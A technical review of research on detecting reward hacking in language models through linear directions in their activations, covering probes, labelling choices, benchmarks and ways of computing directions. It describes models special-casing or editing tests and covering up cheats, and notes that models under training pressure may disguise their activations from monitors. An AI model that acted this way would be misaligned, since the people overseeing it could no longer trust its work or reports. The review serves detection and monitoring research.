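# Low-dimensional structure of cheating and related behaviours in language model activations

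## What it would mean for cheating to have a direction inside a language model

An AI system cheats, or "reward hacks", when it scores highly on the measure its designers chose but fails the task they intended. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do this most visibly when they write programs. For example, a model may be given an exercise with a few automatic tests. Instead of solving the exercise, it writes code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers, so the program passes them but is useless for anything else.

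A language model is a long calculation, and anyone who has the model's files can record its intermediate numbers. Researchers record these numbers while a model cheats and while it works honestly, then look for a difference. The simplest difference would be a single direction, meaning one fixed pattern across thousands of numbers that is strong during cheating and weak otherwise. Most of the direct evidence on whether such a direction exists dates from 2026 and comes from small or mid-sized models whose files are public.

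### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers called a vector. In current models this vector often has more than a thousand entries (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two vectors to it, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a small network that processes each token separately. Researchers call the vector as it is updated the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

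Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (5, 5). A direction is a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8). To find how far the activation lies along the direction, we multiply the matching entries and add the results: 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. This sum is the dot product, also called the projection when one of the two vectors is a direction. Subtracting 7 times the direction from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to the direction and has a projection of zero on it. Any activation can be split this way into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. Ablation removes the part along the direction and lets the model continue with the remainder.

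One direction defines a line. Two independent directions and all their combinations form a plane, and in general a set of directions spans a subspace whose dimension is the number of independent directions in the set. A plane covers only two of the several thousand dimensions in the activation space, so it would be a significant finding if everything in the activations related to cheating lay in one plane.

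### Reading a property with a probe

The usual tool for finding a direction is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations, labels each one as coming from a cheating or an honest attempt, and fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for one class of activations *h* and low for the other. Apart from a rescaling and a shift, the score is the projection of *h* onto the direction of *w*. Fitting the probe does not change the model.

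Researchers mostly report a probe's success as AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three cheating attempts score 5, 3 and 1, and two honest ones score 2 and 0. The cheating attempt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it doesn't reflect how rare the positives are. If ten of ten thousand attempts are cheats, an AUROC of 0.97 means that an average of about three hundred honest attempts score above each cheat.

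### The linear representation hypothesis

The reason to expect a direction, even though a model's layers contain many non-linear steps, is the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah described its two parts in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. The first is that if a text has several features, the activation is the sum of one vector per feature. The second is that the more strongly a feature is present, the longer its vector. In the picture above, if (0.6, 0.8) stands for cheating and (0.8, −0.6) for "this is about sorting lists", then the activation (5, 5) is seven times the cheating vector plus one times the sorting vector.

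It is less clear what the length of an activation's projection onto the cheating direction measures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) separates two readings. For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, length may track the degree. For a property that is either present or absent, length is better read as the strength of the evidence that it is present. Either reading could apply to cheating. A high projection might come from a blatant cheat or from a mild but unmistakable one, and a monitor that raises an alarm above some threshold would treat the two alike.

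Olah's note also points out that a feature can obey both parts of the hypothesis and still need more than one dimension, which the word "direction" tends to obscure. The standard example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), which found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside the small model GPT-2, and a circle takes two dimensions. Cheating might therefore lack a single direction without contradicting the hypothesis.

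Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of the works they review assume the hypothesis in order to justify a method. They distinguish a strong version, on which all features are linear, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that this feature was not one of the "some". They recommend limiting each claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of data. They also describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello, which seemed not to represent the board linearly when researchers probed for black and white pieces, with accuracies of 62 to 75%. When the researchers relabelled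 the same squares as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. A failed probe for cheating may likewise mean only that the researcher has chosen the wrong categories.

The mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, but experimenters keep finding the clearest directions in the middle of the model. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, goes further and uses experiments to argue against both parts of the hypothesis. Cheating may still have a direction, but general arguments for linearity are not enough to assume that it does.

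Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In one large network, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% near the end. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the approach to traits of language models such as honesty and power-seeking. After finding a direction, they also pushed activations along it to change what the model wrote. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for the search for cheating with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful requests, subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones, and tested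 the resulting vectors to select the best. Ablating that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse to list the health benefits of yoga. Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), has found that refusal involves more than one direction.

### Four claims under one phrase

"Cheating has a direction" can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

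Saying that cheating has a direction can mean that a probe separates cheating from honest work on examples outside its training data. Wu and Tang (2026) report a strong result of this kind in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two models, of three and four billion parameters, on programming problems and gave them write access to the tests. They then used 60 pairs of everyday sentences, none about code, to compute a direction for taking illegitimate shortcuts. Projections on this direction separated cheating rollouts (complete attempts at a task) from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions for verbosity, formality and code style. That comparison is a useful control, but the cheating rollouts contained a rewritten test function and the honest ones did not, so the shortcut direction could have been detecting surface differences in the text.

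Saying that cheating has a direction can mean that the information a probe can read about cheating lies in only a few dimensions of the model's activations. A high AUROC is not evidence for this, because a two-class linear probe returns one direction however many dimensions carry the information. To find out whether other dimensions also carry it, a researcher has to remove that direction and test whether a newly trained probe can still detect cheating.

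Saying that cheating has a direction can mean that the model uses the direction to produce the cheating. Lee and colleagues call this representation use, as opposed to representation formation, and complain that the literature conflates the two. Only interventions provide evidence about whether a model uses a direction. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had already graded the evidence in four steps: finding a correlation, manipulating the activity to see whether behaviour changes accordingly, removing the activity to test whether it is necessary, and removing then restoring it to test whether it is sufficient.

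Finally, it can mean that the structure is the same from layer to layer and from one kind of task to another. Older work gives reason for caution here. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test by simple addition and subtraction, but under 30% on a larger one.

### Readable but unused

The gap between reading and use is the easiest to overlook, and two dimensions are enough to show it. Suppose that four rollouts produce these activations:

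| Rollout | First number | Second number | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | cheats |
| B | 2 | 3 | cheats |
| C | −1 | −3 | solves the task |
| D | −2 | −3 | solves the task |

Suppose also that the later layers use only the first number, and that the model cheats whenever it is positive. The second number might track something that merely accompanies cheating in these examples, such as a contradiction between the tests and the instructions. A probe along the second number scores the examples 3, 3, −3 and −3, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1. If we set the second number to zero everywhere, the model still cheats on A and B. If we set the first number to zero instead, the cheating stops, but the probe still scores A and B at 3. The probe therefore separates these four examples perfectly but doesn't explain why the model cheats.

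Real networks can hold readable information that has little or no effect on their output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that adds three numbers. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two and another holds the third, and both can be read perfectly, but the output depends on neither because a further unit computes the whole sum by itself. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's final layer recovered the right answer on trials where the model had given a wrong one, with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compared four language models and found the widest gap between reading and steering in Qwen3 14B. A probe often recovered a concept's parent category reasonably well, but pushing along the same directions only weakly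 changed the words the model predicted.

The most direct measurement comes from Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe for truth in the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the probe into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They then ranked the features by how much the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top entries. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, and removing a larger shared set flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When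 the team ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features. The order of the groups is therefore better supported than the size of the gap, and removing the probe-only features still changed some answers.

A probe can succeed without showing that the model uses the property being probed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe may be detecting a correlate of the property, or may find the property in a place where no later layer uses it. Probes can also miss information that the model does use. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that changed the count when researchers swapped them, although probes could read hardly any count information from them. A probe's failure to find cheating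 therefore does not rule it out.

### Why a behaviour is a hard target

Most of the successful examples concern topics, facts or short answers. Even refusal is close to a single decision, and Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from the few tokens between the end of the request and the first word of the reply. Cheating has no such obvious moment. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) worked with 103 rollouts of a 27-billion-parameter model, 42 of which ended in a successful cheat. Each rollout ran to roughly 80,000 tokens and up to 120 turns, with reasoning, file edits and test runs mixed together. In a rollout that ends in a cheat, the model may arrive at the idea, drop it and return to it before carrying it out. Zou and colleagues recorded one activation for a concept, at the last token before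 the model's answer, but for a process such as lying they recorded activations at every token of the reply. Averaging over 80,000 tokens may be the wrong way to find cheating, because Meek and colleagues noticed that the projection on their direction became volatile shortly before a cheat, which suggests brief spikes more than a steady rise.

The other difficulty is that whether a piece of code cheats depends on what the person who set the task wanted, whereas whether a passage is about chess depends only on the text. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) defines a hack using two scores. The proxy reward comes from the imperfect tests used in training, while the gold reward comes from a full set of tests and stands for the intended task. A solution is a hack when its proxy reward is high and its gold reward is low, which in the paper's fixed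 set of examples means at least 0.8 and below 0.1. The model never sees the gold reward in training. If its activations still distinguish hacks from other solutions, then either the model has worked out from the task what the person wanted, or the activations are really tracking a related feature, such as odd-looking code.

Even the same trick can accompany different states in a model. Beigi and colleagues followed a model through training as it learned to submit an object defined as equal to anything, which passes every comparison in a test. At step 40, the model presented the trick as a valid solution in its written reasoning. At step 80, it expressed doubt. By step 140, it stated that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests anyway. All three count as cheating if we label them by test results, but only the last clearly does if we label them by what the model acknowledges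 in its reasoning. A direction computed from one set of labels need not match a direction computed from the other.

### What a stable direction would be good for

A direction is attractive because it takes little compute to use. One dot product per token would be enough to monitor a model, even when its written reasoning shows no sign of cheating. Meek and colleagues also use their direction to intervene, by capping the projection. They subtract any excess above a set threshold and otherwise leave the model unchanged. Beigi and colleagues hope for early warning during training, since the abilities they track appeared before cheating became common, but their forecasts use the model's answers to direct questions, not its activations.

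These uses depend on different claims. A monitor needs a direction that is readable and stable, but the model need not use that direction. Capping needs the direction to affect the behaviour. Wu and Tang's method requires still more, because it lowers the training reward of rollouts that score high on their shortcut direction. Meek and colleagues deliberately avoid training against their monitor, citing evidence that capable models can learn to disguise their activations under such pressure. The score would then fall while the cheating continued.

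## Defining cheating and collecting labelled examples

The direction can reflect any difference between the cheating examples and the comparison examples, so the definition of cheating and the choice of comparison matter as much as how the direction is calculated.

### Scoring a solution twice

Beigi and colleagues sort programs into four classes using a proxy reward and a gold reward, which are the shares of proxy tests and gold tests that a program passes. A program with a proxy reward below 0.8 is an ordinary failure. A program with a proxy reward of at least 0.8 is robust-honest if its gold reward is also at least 0.8, narrow-honest if its gold reward is between 0.1 and 0.8, and a hack if its gold reward is below 0.1. For example, if there are ten proxy tests and a hundred gold tests, a program that passes nine proxy tests is robust-honest if it passes 90 gold tests, narrow-honest if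 it passes 40, and a hack if it passes 5.

This rule is quick to apply because nobody has to read the code, but for the same reason it mislabels some programs. A program that returns memorised answers to the ten proxy tests and happens to pass fifteen of the hundred gold tests counts as narrow-honest. An honest program with a bug that the proxy tests don't catch can count as a hack. A program that tries to tamper with the tests and crashes counts as an ordinary failure.

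How failed attempts at cheating are labelled can greatly affect a detector's performance. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 173,561 coding rollouts two labels. The first marks an attempt, meaning that the final files show tampering with tests, memorised outputs, special treatment of test inputs or some other bypass. The second marks a success, which is an attempt that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. The paper then trained the same detectors on each label. On problems where the model could edit the tests, activation-based detectors trained on successes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99 for successful cheats, but only 0.13 to 0.65 for attempts in general. Most of the scores for attempts are below 0.5, which means the detectors tended to rank attempts as more honest than honest work, presumably because their negative examples included failed attempts. Detectors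 trained on attempts scored 0.96 or more.

The comparison is a little unfair, since the test set had 2,478 attempts but only 333 successes, 80% of them on three problems. A large gap remained when the team matched the coverage of the two labels. The gap was much smaller on problems where the model could not edit the tests, so success labels are unreliable but not always bad.

Wu and Tang observed that in the first ten or so training steps, their models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own solutions failed. These rollouts look like honest failures if they are judged only by score.

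### Reward seeking, deception and honest mistakes

Whether a rollout is a reward hack depends on what the model does, not why. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, contrasts this with reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score highly and acts accordingly. Either can occur without the other. For example, one game-playing program steered a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. It hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward. A coding model that considers memorising the test answers, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, seeks reward without hacking. If it decides that memorising would score higher and goes ahead, it does both. A model that solves the exercise without thinking about the score does neither.

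When examples are labelled by behaviour, a careful reward seeker gets the same "honest" label as a model that never thinks about scores. If most of the honest examples come from the second kind of model, a direction meant to represent cheating may instead represent thinking about graders. A monitor built on that direction would flag models that think about graders but behave well. Meinke argues that current models are generally reward-seeking, and if so, these false alarms would be common.

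A model can cheat without deceiving anyone, for example by stating in a comment that its code handles only the test cases. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) sorted 92,761 entries from eleven public datasets into six categories, separating deception from gaming a test and from tampering with the code that computes the score. In their example of deception, a model playing a word-guessing game reads the answer from a file, then invents plausible guesses to cover this up. Wu and Tang also computed separate directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated, and only the shortcut direction tracked cheating closely in both of their models.

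Honest mistakes are harder to separate from cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a piece of software from using outdated option names. The researchers had altered a test so that it required an outdated name. The model wrote code that passed the test and justified this as backward compatibility. It is unclear whether the model made up an excuse or misunderstood the task, and checking the test results would not resolve this.

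### Where the examples come from

ImpossibleBench avoids much of this ambiguity by using tests that cannot be passed honestly. Zhong and colleagues took 103 hard programming exercises and 349 repairs to real software, then had a language model alter the tests. One version changes a single expected answer, so that a function whose correct result is 2 has to return 3. The other adds a contradictory copy of a test, so that the same input has to give two different results. A solution that follows the specification fails either version, so any solution that passes must violate it. For the software repairs, the team ran the known correct fix and an empty one against each altered test and discarded the test if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the single-answer alterations and 3.4% of the contradictory ones. The team did not run this check on the programming exercises because they came without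 standard solutions.

How often a model cheats on these tasks depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the contradictory exercises, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions became stricter. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and pass all tests, which is impossible, so a model that cheats under that prompt is partly following instructions. The strictest prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. Models also differ in how they cheat. On the contradictory repair tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of four methods. If a model nearly always cheats by editing tests, a "cheating direction" in its activations might only represent editing test files.

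ImpossibleBench can also yield very few cheats. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, extracts a cheating direction from a model that cheated on about eight of the 103 exercises (7.8%). Meek and colleagues had 42 cheats from the same number of tasks.

School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor and colleagues released in 2025, covers writing as well as code. Each request states how the answer will be scored, and the scoring method has an obvious weakness. For each request, the dataset supplies one answer that exploits the weakness and one that does the task honestly. *U-Space* (2026) also uses matched pairs, 100 in total, covering 33 tricks such as keyword stuffing, invented citations and sentences addressed to the judge. Because padding makes an answer longer, *U-Space* also reports how well length alone separates the pairs.

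Pairing keeps the topic constant, but the answers are written in advance, so the activations show how a model reads a cheat, which may differ from how it produces one. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) instead trained models on School of Reward Hacks and recorded activations while those models wrote their own answers. A second version of each model, trained on ordinary instructions, supplied the honest examples. They labelled each answer by the version that wrote it, so an honest answer from the cheating version still counts as cheating. The two versions also learned from different material, so a classifier could detect other habits they picked up from it. The team therefore compared the classifier's labels with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. For models trained on some cheating data, agreement ranged from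 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

In other experiments, models learn to exploit a loophole during training. Beigi and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter coding model for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses, and showed it only the problem statement. Wu and Tang gave their models write access to the tests but did not prompt them to use it. The models in these experiments were not told to cheat, and researchers can compare activations from before and after the cheating appears.

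But researchers have to choose the loophole carefully. A model should almost never use it before training, so that they can observe the model learning to use it. The prompt also shouldn't seem to ask for it. If a prompt mentions a test function and the model writes a lenient one, the model may have misunderstood what the function is for. Researchers can test for this by explaining in the prompt that the function will grade the answer, then checking whether the model still overrides it. They should avoid using omissions as evidence, because a model that leaves out a function may have forgotten it. The difficulty of the problems matters too. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, one of their two models kept solving them honestly and never went back to cheating.

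Jiang and colleagues used the most direct method, which was to prompt the model in ways that allow shortcuts. One prompt tells it to pass the tests "by any means necessary". They did this because only 0.9% of 4,000 rollouts under a neutral prompt contained a shortcut. They define a shortcut by what the designer wants, which is a general solution, so a shortcut counts even when the prompt allows it, though one could object that this isn't cheating. Their detectors still scored 0.96 to 1.00 on rollouts whose prompts gave no such permission, so the detectors were not merely detecting the permission.

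### What to compare cheating with

Even with perfect labels for cheating, the choice of comparison changes what a direction means. In the simplest cases, rollouts differ in three ways:

| Rollout | Passes the tests | Solves the task | Takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cheat | yes | no | yes |
| Honest success | yes | yes | no |
| Honest failure | no | no | no |
| Failed cheat | no | no | yes |

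A successful cheat differs from an honest success both in taking a shortcut and in not solving the task, so a direction found by comparing them might represent being unable to solve the task. A successful cheat also differs from an honest failure in two ways, the shortcut and the test result. Only a failed cheat and an honest failure differ in the shortcut alone, which is another reason to label attempted cheats, including those that fail.

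Every honest rollout on ImpossibleBench fails the tests, so Meek and colleagues compare sentences in which the model pursues a cheat with sentences in which it openly declines to, for instance by accepting that the tests will fail. In both kinds of sentence, the model has usually noticed the conflict and is close to a decision, so the comparison cancels out much of what they share. It does not completely isolate cheating, because declining usually goes together with handing in the work. Meek and colleagues acknowledge that pushing activations away from cheating also pushes the model towards finishing.

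Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, so a detector could also do well just by recognising the problem. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by comparing cheating and honest rollouts only within the same problem, then averaging over the 239 test problems that have both. Meek and colleagues have one rollout per task, so they compare sentences within each rollout.

### Considering a cheat and committing to one

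A single label for a whole rollout doesn't show the cheats that a model considers and then drops, even in rollouts that end honestly. Meek and colleagues split their transcripts into pieces about a sentence long and had another language model, GLM-5, label each piece. Many of the pieces that GLM-5 labelled as hacking only discussed a possible cheat, and some went on to reject it.

Meek and colleagues therefore ran a second round of judging for one of their methods. They kept a sentence only if the model proposed, planned, justified or carried out the cheat in it. They excluded remarks that the tests contradict each other, but kept sentences in which the model hesitated and went ahead anyway. After this filter and a limit on length, 108 examples remained, from 13 of the 24 rollouts set aside for fitting. The direction they compute from averages uses the labels without this filter, so it probably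 reflects some thinking about cheating as well as the decision to cheat. That would be a problem for a monitor, because it could flag a model that considers a cheat and rejects it, which is the behaviour we want.

The sentences that decline to cheat come from the same 42 rollouts, all of which ended in a cheat. GLM-5 had instructions to grade each sentence on its own, even if the model reversed itself immediately afterwards. These refusals are real but temporary, and they may differ from those of a model that stays honest to the end. Sentence labels also miss some cheats, because 5 of the 24 rollouts used for fitting contain no sentence marked as hacking. Meek and colleagues separately labelled the 166 tool calls that wrote code, which catches cheats that the model carries out without discussing them.

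### How far to trust the judges

GLM-5's hacking labels reached an F1 of 0.784 against human labels. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are cheating with the share of cheating sentences that are flagged. If the two shares were equal, about one in five of the sentences GLM-5 flagged would not be cheating, and it would miss about one in five cheating sentences.

Errors like these do less damage if they are random. If a random fifth of the flagged sentences are really ordinary ones, the average of the flagged set moves a fifth of the way towards the ordinary average. The difference between the two averages shrinks to four-fifths of its true length but keeps its direction. If the judge tends to flag any sentence containing the word "workaround", however, the direction shifts towards representing that word, and collecting more data will not correct it.

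Jiang and colleagues report better agreement. A second language model matched their labels on 95.9% of 107,035 rollouts, and a human auditor assisted by a language model matched them on 97% of 305. But the team at first missed some attempts because they sent the judge only rollouts that passed the visible tests or changed them. When they checked the rest, they found 8,413 more, about a quarter of the final total.

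Language models also get worse at spotting cheats as tasks become more realistic. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheats on the short exercises but 42 to 65% on the software repairs. Quan and colleagues' four strongest detectors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts with tool use than on other data. These are the settings where researchers would most like to find a direction and where they rely most on judges.

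Judges can also agree closely on labels that don't measure cheating. Beigi and colleagues' two judges agreed with each other on 94% of labels and with humans on 92%. The team showed the model a fixed solution and asked whether it was correct, whether flawed tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. The judges scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how clear and specific it was. Replies that scored 4 or 5 became positive examples, and those that scored 0 or 1 became negative ones. The resulting directions therefore represent how clearly the model assesses a solution when asked, and it can assess an honest solution just as clearly.

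The main activation studies combine these choices as follows.

| Study | Model | Task | How cheating arises | How it is labelled | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meek and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | ImpossibleBench exercises with contradictory tests | The tests rule out honest success | GLM-5 labels sentences and code edits | 103 rollouts, 42 cheats: 24 for fitting, 8 for validation, 10 for testing |
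| Beigi and colleagues | Seven models, mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeContests problems | Training on incomplete tests | Test scores for cheating; two judges' scores of the model's replies for the directions | 3,200 training problems, 450 for probing |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini (4B), Llama-3.2-3B | LeetCode problems | Training with write access to the tests | Whether the model rewrites the tests | 80 everyday sentence pairs per concept: 60 for fitting, 20 for validation |
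| Jiang and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-8B | CodeContests problems | Prompts that permit shortcuts | GPT-5.4 judges the final files; a rule covers the remaining rollouts | 173,561 rollouts, 34,273 with attempts |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B | Requests from School of Reward Hacks | Training on written examples of cheating | Which version of the model wrote the text | A cheating version, an ordinary version and four mixtures per model |
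| *U-Space* | Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Magistral 1.1 | Writing and other requests in plain language | Ready-made answers | Matched cheating and honest answers | 100 pairs, 70 for construction |
| *Steering Away From Shortcuts* | A coding model | ImpossibleBench exercises | The tests rule out honest success | Any pass counts as a cheat | 103 tasks, 7.8% cheating rate |

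## Computing a candidate direction

Several methods compute a direction from labelled activations, and they can produce quite different results on the same data. The simplest method is also the most widely used.

### The difference in means

Subtracting the mean activation of the honest examples, μ₋, from the mean activation of the cheating examples, μ₊, gives the vector *v* = μ₊ − μ₋. Dividing *v* by its length gives the direction.

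Suppose activations have three numbers, the cheating average is (2, 1, 0) and the honest average is (0, 1, 1). Then *v* = (2, 0, −1), with length √5, or about 2.24. A new activation (1.5, 3, 0.5) has a dot product of 3 + 0 − 0.5 = 2.5 with *v*, so its projection is 2.5 / 2.24 = 1.12. The two class averages project to 1.79 and −0.45, with a midpoint of 0.67. The new activation's projection is above the midpoint, so it falls on the cheating side. Its unusually high second number doesn't affect the projection because the two classes have the same average there.

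*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used this vector to classify statements as true or false, and many later papers follow it in calling the vector a "mass-mean" probe. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) describes the method as the most common way to build steering vectors for language models, and applies it to a network that generates particle-physics data. The method has no settings to tune and works with few examples.

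*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for using the mean difference. Suppose each honest activation *h*₋ has a cheating partner *h*₊, and we want one vector *v* that moves every honest activation as close as possible to its partner. The average squared error, |*h*₊ − *h*₋ − *v*|², is smallest when *v* is the mean of the differences, because an average always minimises squared distance. However, the best vector for moving activations need not be the best for telling honest and cheating ones apart.

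### Correcting for unequal spread

The mean difference ignores how much each number varies within a class. In the example above, *v* gives the first number twice the weight of the third. Suppose the first number has a variance of 4 in each class, for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as the length of the program, while the third has a variance of only 0.25. If the numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, projecting onto *v* gives an AUROC of about 0.81.

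Dividing each entry of *v* by the variance of the corresponding number gives (2/4, 0, −1/0.25) = (0.5, 0, −4) and raises the AUROC to about 0.94. This direction relies mostly on the steady third number, whereas the plain difference put most of its weight on the noisier first number.

The general formula is *w* = Σ⁻¹*v*, where Σ is the covariance matrix, computed after subtracting its class average from each example. Its entries measure how much each number varies and how much each pair varies together. Statisticians have used this correction, called linear discriminant analysis, since the 1930s.

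Accounting for covariance can change which class an activation appears to belong to. Suppose the second number also has a variance of 4, and that whenever it is 1 above its average, the first number tends to be 0.5 above its own (a covariance of 2). The new activation's second number is 3, which is 2 above the average in both classes. We would therefore expect its first number to be about 3 if the model was cheating and about 1 if it was honest. The actual value, 1.5, is closer to the honest one, and the third number is halfway between the class averages. The corrected vector is now about (0.67, −0.33, −4). It gives the activation a score of −2.00, below the midpoint's −1.67, which puts the activation on the honest side, although the plain difference put it on the cheating side.

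The correction needs a lot of data. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, and studies of cheating often have a few dozen rollouts and thousands of dimensions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) deals with this by reducing 2,304-dimensional activations to the 200 directions along which they vary most. Another solution is to blend Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix, as Meek and colleagues do when they need its inverse to measure how far an intervention moves activations.

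The correction also depends on the irrelevant variation staying the same. If the first number stops tracking program length on a new kind of task, adjusting for length may make results worse. Marks and Tegmark therefore recommend the correction only when the test data come from the same source as the training data. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the corrected vector to measure accuracy and the plain difference to trace what the model computes.

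### The first principal component of paired differences

If the examples come in matched pairs, we can subtract within each pair to get difference vectors, *d*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ₊ − *h*ᵢ₋. Zou and colleagues use the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which the vectors vary most, as their "reading vector". They report that differences work better than raw activations when the two examples in a pair differ only in the concept.

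Principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences can remove the direction we want, because it normally begins by subtracting their average, which is the difference in means. If every pair differed by exactly (2, −1), this would leave only zeros and no component to find. Zou and colleagues avoid this for processes such as lying by reversing the sign of every second difference. The list becomes (2, −1), (−2, 1) and so on, which averages to zero and varies only along the direction we want. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, offers PCA on the plain differences and also a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which has the same effect as including every difference with both signs.

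Even then, the first principal component can miss the concept. Suppose that one pair differs by (2, 3) and another by (2, −3). The mean difference is (2, 0), which is what the pairs have in common. But the differences are larger along the second coordinate, so the first principal component is (0, 1), and the two differences point in opposite directions along it. Im and Li found a similar problem in activations from questions about whether a model accepts correction, where the component was almost at a right angle to the direction separating the two kinds of answer. But their version of the method does not alternate the signs, so it may perform worse than the one Zou and colleagues used.

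The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because *u* and −*u* describe the same line. *EasySteer* chooses the sign by checking which class has the higher average projection and flipping the vector if necessary. The method's advantage is that researchers who have pairs need labels only to choose the sign.

In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) computed a direction for deception in a reasoning model. They showed the model factual statements under different instructions, one of which threatened it with deletion if it told the truth. They recorded the activation at the last token, subtracted the activation for the same statement under the contrasting instruction, and took the first principal component of the differences. This component detected deception with 89% accuracy. But one instruction in every pair contains a threat, so the component could partly represent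 being threatened.

### Logistic regression

A logistic regression probe turns the score *w*·*h* + *b* into a probability of cheating, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)). Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a loss, which is −log *p* for each cheating example and −log(1 − *p*) for each honest one. Researchers usually add a penalty on the length of *w*, because a probe with more dimensions than examples can usually separate the training data perfectly in many ways, most of them useless on new data.

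Logistic regression is closely related to the difference in means. If *w* and *b* start at zero, every example has a probability of 0.5. The first training step then adds the cheating activations to *w* and subtracts the honest ones with equal weight, so if the classes are the same size, *w* moves exactly along the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋. In later steps, examples that the probe already classifies confidently have little effect on *w*, which turns towards whatever separates the difficult ones. Im and Li warn that *w* can end up far from the difference in means when there are few examples.

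Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the directions for truth and an unrelated feature are not perpendicular. Logistic regression tilts its vector to avoid interference from the unrelated feature, much as the covariance correction does. The tilted vector classifies better but no longer points along the truth direction. It may therefore be better for detecting cheating, while the plain difference in means may be better for studying how the model represents it.

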